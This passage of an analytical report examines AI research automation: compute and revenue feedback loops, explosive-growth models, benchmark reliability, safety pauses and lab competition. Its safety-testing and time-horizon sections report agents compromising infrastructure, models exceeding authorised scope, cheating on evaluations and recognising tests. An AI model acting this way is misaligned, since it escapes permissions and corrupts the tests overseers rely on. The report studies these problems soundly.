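where $g_H$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, $g_{\text{compute}}$ is the growth rate of total research and training compute, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more training compute. The $1$ in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and $r$ is the effect of the better algorithms that the extra experiments produce. With their estimate of 0.454 for $\eta$ and an r of 0.95, ten times the compute gives a horizon nearly eight times as long.

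If $\eta$ is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line across about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its amount of data. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families, and they inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks.

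The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow years. If the flattening in the two model families is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of the two years in the main forecast.

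The calendar dates are already doubtful because they extrapolate a seven-month doubling time, METR has since measured faster growth, and OpenAI's plans have probably changed. The link between compute growth and horizon growth is more useful than the dates, but it depends on leaving out research labour. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They didn't add a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers. They say their main model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the delays can't count as evidence against one. The delays are estimates of how much a compute slowdown would set back progress if the loop stays open.

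### When revenue buys the chips

The supply of compute isn't entirely independent of AI progress, because better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. Those chips train better models and run more experiments. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, this economic loop joins the research loop, and progress accelerates if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}) > 1$$

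Here $Y$ is the money available, either one lab's revenue or the output of the whole economy. $T$ is training compute, $D$ is data, $E$ is experimental compute and $K$ is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The first term is the research loop. The second is money spent on training compute and data, and the third is money spent on compute for research.

In the earlier example of a lab whose loop fades, the elasticities are 0.8 and 0.9 along the AI path and 0.1 from past ideas, so the first term is 0.80. Suppose that 1% more capability brings in 0.2% more revenue, that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.8%, and that 1% more research compute raises the pace of discovery by 0.5%. Leaving data aside, the other two terms add 0.16 and 0.09, which brings the total to 1.05, and the lab accelerates. If revenue responded half as strongly, the total would be 0.92 and progress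 would still fade.

This acceleration wouldn't pass the fixed-chip test, because a shortage of chips or power can stop it even if revenue keeps coming in. The formula also assumes that twice the money adds chips twice as fast. That is reasonable for one lab, which can buy more without raising prices much, but it is a poor assumption for all the labs at once, because their extra spending would partly push up prices until new factories opened.

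The least certain number is how much revenue better AI brings in. Frontier labs' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, fund most of the labs' spending. Labs can therefore spend more on the loop than they earn for a while, but a loss of investor confidence could slow it before any technical limit does. Labs also capture only part of the value they create. In one set of experiments, the benefit to chatbot users substantially exceeded what AI companies earned from them, and labs can't use that extra value to buy chips.

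The wider economy has responded only weakly to AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. A gain of that size across the world economy would be worth about $1 trillion a year, roughly what companies already spend annually on AI infrastructure.

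### Explosive growth within six years

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much more dramatic result from the same kind of model. They divide the economy into sectors that do research, and progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. Economic output also pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

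They express the condition as a matrix containing the strength of every link. Each entry is the percentage by which the pace of progress in one sector rises when the level of another rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the links, exceeds one. Suppose there are only two sectors, software and chip technology. Software's feedback on itself is 0.8 and chip technology's is 0.5, so neither could accelerate alone. If 1% better chips speed up software research by 0.6%, and 1% better software speeds up chip research by 0.2%, the eigenvalue is 1.03 and progress in both accelerates. If 1% better software speeds up chip research by only 0.1%, the eigenvalue is 0.94 and progress in both slows.

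A small amount of automation outside software can therefore be enough to keep growth accelerating, which helps explain the paper's best-known result. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years.

The six years start when software research is fully automated, and the simulation doesn't predict when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues find that the bottlenecks in the model don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but that leaves open whether it would. Ord's objection to a mathematical singularity, that every turn of a loop takes some minimum time, is stronger here than for software because a turn that involves building a chip factory takes years. The simulation reaches infinity in six years, which allows only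 a few such turns. The result is therefore better evidence that feedback between sectors can be powerful than that the world could build the factories that quickly.

An earlier Forethought report estimates the chance that each of three of these loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software feedback, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. The report explains its reasoning only in words and draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two aren't independent. The order of the odds is still informative, because the loop most likely to sustain itself, making more chips, is also the one that has to wait for factories and power stations.

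Halperin has worked on both the simulation and the argument that we could run out of GDP, and the two are compatible. They differ in how strongly output responds to better AI. If automation makes the economy grow quickly enough, the extra output can pay for the chips, and the limit on spending rises. If the response stays near what the executives expect, investment has to slow down. On the rough spending path above, AI spending would equal nearly a quarter of today's world output by the sixth year. Economic growth would have to speed up well before then to sustain that spending.

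## Whether progress can be measured reliably

More chips and more automated researchers help a lab only if the lab can tell which ideas work. Automated researchers use evaluations to find out whether a change helped, labs use them to decide whether a model is fit to use, and outsiders use them to judge how fast AI is progressing.

If an automated researcher's tests are unreliable, the lab keeps changes that don't work, and progress slows. If a lab can't trust its safety tests, it has to either stop and investigate or go ahead without knowing the risk. If public measures of progress are unreliable, people outside the lab could miss that a loop has closed, or think it has closed when it hasn't.

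### What it costs to check a change

A kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip. An agent can check a faster kernel in seconds by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. To check a new architecture, the agent has to train at least one model, and a small model may not show gains that depend on scale.

Random variation widens the gap in chip time between short and long experiments, because runs must be repeated. Suppose a change brings a 1% improvement, but results typically vary by 2% from run to run. To distinguish the improvement from luck, an agent needs about 32 runs with the change and 32 without it. That comparison takes about an hour of chip time if each run takes a minute, and 64 days if each run takes a day.

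Inference speed is about as easy to check as a kernel. Some mathematics is also easy to check, because a program can verify every step of a formal proof. Choosing a research direction is at the other extreme, because success may be hard to define and take months to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work. When results are easy to score, a lab's agents can test more ideas, and the lab can also train better agents on the results.

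Unreliable scoring wastes much of this advantage. In Karpathy's experiment, about 20 of 700 changes helped. A test that passed 90% of the helpful changes and 5% of the others would accept 18 good changes and 34 useless ones. If it passed only 1% of the others, it would accept 7 useless ones. The share of accepted changes that work would rise from 35% to 72% without any improvement in the ideas.

### Optimising against a flawed score

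A score can also reward something other than what the lab wants. The Arena leaderboard ranks AI models by people's votes on their answers. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to improve its ranking, and of possibly training on test data. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the claims. It also cites an analysis in which additional Arena-style data improved models' results on tests derived from the Arena. So a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the leaderboard, whether or not the claims about Llama 4 are true.

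Picking the highest-scoring variant can by itself produce a misleading score. Suppose a lab tests 20 equally good variants, and random error typically moves each score by 10 points. On average, the top score will be about 19 points above that variant's true level. With 1,000 variants, the average error in the top score rises to about 32 points. For comparison, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies' models on the Arena in March 2026. Automated research makes this problem worse because agents can try far more variants than people can.

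A lab that picks the variant with the highest score can correct for luck by scoring it again on a test that it didn't use to make the choice. But the second test won't correct a bias that both tests share. If voters prefer confident answers, for example, a second vote will favour the same variant.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that feed the research loop narrow capability, $C_1$, and those that produce economic output broad capability, $C_2$. If AI improves fastest where scoring is cheap, narrow capability could accelerate alone. Broad capability accelerates too only if it meets a further condition:

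$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

The first two terms represent the research loop. The last, the "superelasticity", measures how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises.

Suppose the research loop has a strength of 1.05, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.1%. The combined strength is then 0.95. By the time efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing 26% faster than at the start, while broad capability is growing 21% more slowly.

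This could happen if, for instance, data for hard-to-check work ran short. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also say that dividing capabilities cleanly into two kinds is a strong simplification. An AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

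AI capabilities have been very uneven. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The computer-use gap may have narrowed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

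Measuring broad capability also takes a lot of human work. OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people to build a test of everyday tasks such as budgeting and meal planning, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. About 100 users then wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and they had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% overall, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. This is OpenAI's own test, but it suggests that broad capability is improving quickly too. Labs can also use such criteria for training, so how far narrow progress spreads may depend on how many criteria people can write, or on whether AI learns to write them.

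### Safety testing and the pauses of 2026

A lab can have a more capable model and still be unable to use it safely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Longer interruptions followed.

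| What OpenAI stopped | When | Stated reason | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To secure its research environments and extend monitoring | Yes |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold in August | To test safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment | Yes, on 28 August |
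| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Yes, on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved by late September | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

OpenAI said in its August statement that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI's later report *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted.

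The September pause affected automated research more directly, because it also covered OpenAI's internal use of its best models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own agents found previously unknown weaknesses when asked to test its defences. OpenAI repaired these and restricted internet access before restarting. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

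Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the GPT-6.1 release. The more specific reason in the table comes from Reuters' account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. A cancelled release doesn't necessarily slow the research loop, because a lab may still be able to use the model internally, but it does delay the revenue that would pay for more chips.

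These interruptions were short, and some research continued throughout. But if every generation of AI needs such a check, no generation can take less time than its check. Two extra weeks lengthen a three-month generation by about 15%, but would lengthen it by nearly half if faster research cut it to one month.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation could accelerate safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. For example, if a model tries to hide misbehaviour, a better test result doesn't establish that the model is safer.

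One difficulty in measuring progress is that a good result for one version of a model can't replace a test of the next. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of this kind of behaviour.

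Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A lab would then need more realistic tests or closer monitoring, and both take time.

Nothing in this process forces a lab to wait. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development when it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, but OpenAI itself decides when that is. Outside reviewers may judge the same evidence differently. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

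### The ceiling on time horizons

Public measures of progress have also fallen behind the models they test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using at the time. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time has to be estimated from a few very long tasks, or is longer than any of them.

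In January, METR (2026) tried to extend the range of its measurements by expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. These long tasks were still only about 14% of the total, and small choices in the analysis still affected the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a single modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

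A more serious failure came in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task, more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
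|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was a reasonable way to assess one model, but it is a poor way to detect an acceleration, because an evaluator who relies on the old trend to interpret unclear results may miss a departure from it.

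METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update whose title describes research capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives updated figures, which it attributes to the news outlet The Information: a time horizon of about a working week for recent models and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The 16-hour ceiling was therefore a limit of one set of tasks, and METR could raise it by adding longer ones. At this pace, though, the tasks need to become about ten times longer each year.

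Testing AI on longer tasks doesn't remove the difference between work a computer can score and ordinary research. According to METR's earlier tracker, agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time-horizon forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. He finds that the length of tasks AI could do with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

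Company records are closer to real research, but staff may give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam's data also include little or nothing from Anthropic. His evidence is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a measure of automated research, but it can't show how quickly AI research is becoming automated at every lab.

### Errors in the tests and early saturation

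A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish between models. Stanford HAI says that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% on its unfamiliar puzzle environments. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, but with special software around the model. Live Science reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, so part of the apparent progress depended on the setup.

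On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to the 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. The tier has only 43 problems, so a better model could solve only about one more. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

Benchmark errors can also make progress look slower than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose up to about 16% of the benchmark's total marks on these problems without making a mistake. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores.

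Even reports about benchmark errors can be misleading. Stanford HAI gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but that figure doesn't apply to the whole test. It comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong et al., 2025), in which experts checked the 50 questions that a statistical method had flagged as most suspicious and found 21 of them invalid. The error rate among the remaining questions could be much lower.

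Outsiders also can't test unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that the recent acceleration is visible only when analysts include these models. METR had access to results from such models at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choices made in the analysis.

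According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. If he is right, labs have the most reason to withhold the evidence that outsiders most need.

### Can AI build its own tests?

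If AI could design and score reliable tests, measurement would no longer depend on human effort. In its November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are for public models, and labs' internal models may do better. Still, designing a test requires the kind of judgement that is hardest to train. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters and be hard to exploit, and nobody can check either with a quick automatic score.

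AI can already help find invalid benchmark questions. Truong and colleagues' method looks for unusual patterns in many models' answers and flags questions for experts to review first. It takes about a minute for a benchmark of around 1,000 questions. In the best case, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were invalid. But no single method found every invalid question, and people still made the final decision.

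A lab could decide whether to trust an AI-written test by checking whether its predictions are right. For example, if the test ranks 50 training methods on small models, the lab can train larger models with some high-ranked and some low-ranked methods and see whether the order holds. Stanford HAI also describes a proposal for stricter public tests, with supervised test sessions, regularly replaced questions and delayed publication of results.

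When agents select the best results, experts should recheck those results as well as a random sample. Suppose experts recheck 100 randomly chosen scores and find no errors. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all scores are wrong. Among 1,000 results, that still allows almost 30 errors, and inflated scores are likely to be near the top, where agents make their selections.

Confirming only the best results could keep the human workload manageable. If a lab confirms only the top ten, its experts have about the same amount of work whether agents produce 1,000 results or 10,000. But each confirmation may need a large training run, and the lab still needs people to decide what counts as better wherever no reliable score exists.

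## What each outcome would do to competition

The threshold between fading progress and self-sustaining acceleration also determines whether the gap between two labs shrinks or widens. Suppose both have the same staff and chips, but one has more efficient software. If the total elasticity is below one, growth slows as efficiency rises, so the lab behind grows faster and the gap shrinks. If it is exactly one, both labs grow at the same rate. If it is above one, the leading lab's advantage makes it grow faster, so the gap widens.

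### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, but three months later, and neither lab learns from the other. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be with the same three-month lead after 17 months on three different paths.

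| Time each doubling takes | Leader's advantage at the start | Advantage after 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% longer than the one before | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Always 4.5 months | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 24% less than the one before | 1.6 times | 14 times |

The last row shows the accelerating path from the worked example by Chan and colleagues, at the end of the ninth doubling. The advantage widens mostly in the later doublings, and is still only 2.2 times after three doublings and 3.4 times after five.

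In every row the follower reaches the leader's present level three months later, so a 14-fold advantage matters only if the leader can use it to gain something lasting in that time. With equal chips, the leader could run 14 times as many automated researchers of the same quality. It might use them to win customers, pay for more chips or find security flaws in its rivals' systems.

Ord expects AI-driven research to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But generation time, which he also discusses, limits how much the gap can widen. If each lab replaces its automated researchers only once every three months, a follower one generation behind trails by a factor of about 3.5, instead of 14, after nine generations.

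A difference in resources can matter more than a head start. Suppose the two labs start at the same point on the accelerating path, but the follower has fewer chips, so at any given level of efficiency it improves half as fast as the leader did. When the leader finishes its ninth doubling, its software is more than 100 times as efficient as the follower's. If the doublings came at a steady pace instead, the leader's software would be about four times as efficient after the same period.

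### Compute and power

Labs buy chips in a market, so a rival with enough money can follow the leader. If progress depends on growing research effort, the resulting gap also has a limit. In the Jones equation, two labs whose research effort grows at the same rate settle at

$$\frac{A_1}{A_2} = \left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{r}$$

where $A$ is each lab's algorithmic efficiency and $R$ its research effort. With an r of 1, a lab with twice the research effort ends up with software twice as efficient, and the gap then stops growing. The smaller lab can close it by matching the larger one's effort. In a closed loop there is no such resting point.

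Chip scarcity therefore tends to preserve gaps between labs. It slows the leader, but it also makes catching up harder, because a rival that raises money today may have to wait behind customers who ordered earlier. Suppliers that can't fill every order may also favor buyers who can commit to the largest purchases. Five companies already hold most of the world's AI compute, so a lab that one of them owns or finances has an advantage that new investors can't quickly match.

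Cunningham and colleagues think the economic loop, in which revenue buys more chips, already operates within individual firms. The loop widens the gaps between labs if the best model attracts most customers. If two labs start with equal research budgets, and one triples its budget every year while the other doubles its own, the first lab's budget will be 2.25 times the second's after two years. Investors can offset this by funding the lab that is behind.

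Electricity has a more mixed effect. A lab that already has grid connections keeps its advantage while others wait for theirs, since money does little to shorten the wait. But the leader usually needs the most power and may run out of suitable sites first. A smaller rival can keep growing at sites with too little power for the leader, which narrows the gap.

### Measurement and people

Public benchmarks help followers see which of the leader's models improved and at what, and followers can use the same tests to check their own attempts. Private tests put followers at a disadvantage. A lab that has learned which small experiments predict the results of large ones wastes less compute, and followers can't learn this from its released models.

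Safety checks slow the leader first, because it is the first to build systems with unfamiliar risks. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead if its rivals kept working. If every lab must stop for the same check when it reaches the same capability, their order stays the same. Followers may finish the check faster by learning from the leader's mistakes.

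Dependence on skilled people also narrows the gaps between labs, because researchers can change employers and bring what they know. Automation could weaken this effect. A researcher who designs experiments and then leaves has a good idea of what worked and why. If thousands of agents did the work instead, much of that knowledge may exist only in logs and model weights, which stay with the lab. A lab that needs fewer people would therefore be both faster and harder to copy.

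### How knowledge reaches rivals

The three-month example assumed that nothing leaks, but rivals learn from published papers, new employees and the leader's products. They can train their models on a released model's answers, a form of the distillation described earlier. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it.

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones has varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a benchmark called WeirdML and finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first very capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024.

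The table assumes that rivals learn everything the leader knows after a fixed delay. The effect of a given delay depends on how fast the leader is moving. The last column shows the end of the ninth doubling on the accelerating path.

| Delay before rivals learn the leader's methods | Leader's advantage with steady 4.5-month doublings | Advantage on the accelerating path |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.1 times | 2 times |
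| 1 month | 1.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 14 times |
| 4 months | 1.9 times | 23 times |

If leaks reach rivals after one month instead of three, the leader's final advantage falls from 14 times to 3.3 times. But for it to stay at 1.6 times, rivals would need to learn the leader's methods within about ten days. They could read a paper and copy code that quickly, especially with AI help, but hiring people and training a model usually take longer.

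Imitation also depends on access, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model that its developer uses only in-house. A follower that wants to lead also still has to find something new.

Diffusion shrinks the leader's advantage but doesn't necessarily slow the field, because ideas that pass between labs speed up every lab that receives them. As in the earlier example of two labs with weak loops, this exchange could sustain an acceleration that neither lab could sustain alone. The labs would then stay close together while all advancing very quickly.

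### How often the lead changes

Recent models have held the lead only briefly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", but it often passed between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch's scores and release dates also put OpenAI first from 10 June to 18 November 2025, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. These longer spells matter more for competition between labs than the seven-week median does.

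Small differences in score can also decide who counts as the leader. Epoch AI counts any higher top score as a change of leader, even when the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, and it sometimes revises old scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. It scored higher than both in the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, but lower than both in the June data.

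### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing a gap in points by that rate gives a rough gap in months. The table does this for scores from June 2026.

| Developer and model | ECI score | Points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Rough gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | Less than 1 |
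| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

On these scores, two labs were level and the rest were about five months or more behind. But the uncertainty ranges are wide. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 152.5 to 163.0, which overlaps the intervals for the top two models. The models also came out at different times, and several labs have released better ones since.

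The top models look more evenly matched on the Arena because it measures which answers people prefer. The top four were less than 25 points apart in March 2026, compared with roughly 97 points a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI. Arena scores work much like chess ratings, so a 22-point difference, the gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth, means that people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. With a 97-point difference, they would prefer it about 64% of the time.

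xAI was second on the Arena in March, while its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, is last in the ECI table. People may not notice the difference between two models in ordinary conversation even if one is much better at difficult coding or mathematics. Those skills matter more for automated research, so the ECI is the better guide here, although neither measure tests research directly.

The same difference affects comparisons between countries. Stanford HAI concludes from the Arena, where the best American model led by 39 points in March, that the gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead the ECI since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

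### Open-weight models

Open-weight models show how quickly capabilities become available to everyone. Between January and late May 2026, the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month estimate is generous to open models because Epoch counted one as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open model must instead have a higher central score, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

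According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model's lead over the best open one on the Arena fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026 as labs released reasoning models. This fits a pattern in which one lab finds a new method, gains a temporary lead and loses much of it as the method spreads. Automated research could produce new methods before the old ones have finished spreading.

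### Why private gaps may be larger

These comparisons mostly cover released models, but a lab does its research with its best model. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so research could become heavily automated without outsiders noticing. Epoch's June table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers used before its release, but gives no ECI score for it.

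Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. Labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests.

Public scores understate a leader's advantage only if the leader holds its models back longer than its rivals do. Suppose the leader uses each model internally for three months before release, while a follower releases its models at once. A four-month private lead then looks like a one-month lead in public. If both labs wait three months, the public gap is accurate, and if only the follower waits, the public gap is too large.

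An accelerating lab would have more reason to wait before releasing a model. Each month of delay would keep a larger advantage from its rivals, and they couldn't train on the model's answers. But the lab would give up revenue while its costs kept rising. A lab with a rich parent company could afford this for longer than one that depends on customers and new investors.

### Whether one lab would pull away

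No one has tested the winner-take-all argument, because there hasn't been a closed loop. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even small differences in technical skill between labs could lead to large differences in capability and power, for example leaving Anthropic or the US government with capabilities vastly superior to anyone else's. This is a possible consequence of an acceleration, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

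They also expect a self-sustaining acceleration to make extra compute and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. The effect on competition depends on who gets the money. Investors would fund the leader if they think it can't be caught, but they have good reason to fund a cheaper rival if they think the leader's methods will soon spread.

Chan and colleagues are more concerned with states. A country might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that prospect could lead rivals to threaten or take action first. They also note that the spread of capabilities or technology could help preserve checks on power. A follower's response can therefore affect the outcome, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that the follower just continues its research.

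So far, the evidence that labs will stay close comes mainly from the market. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving. Stanford HAI sees competition shifting towards cost, reliability and usefulness in particular fields, because customers find the leading models harder to tell apart.

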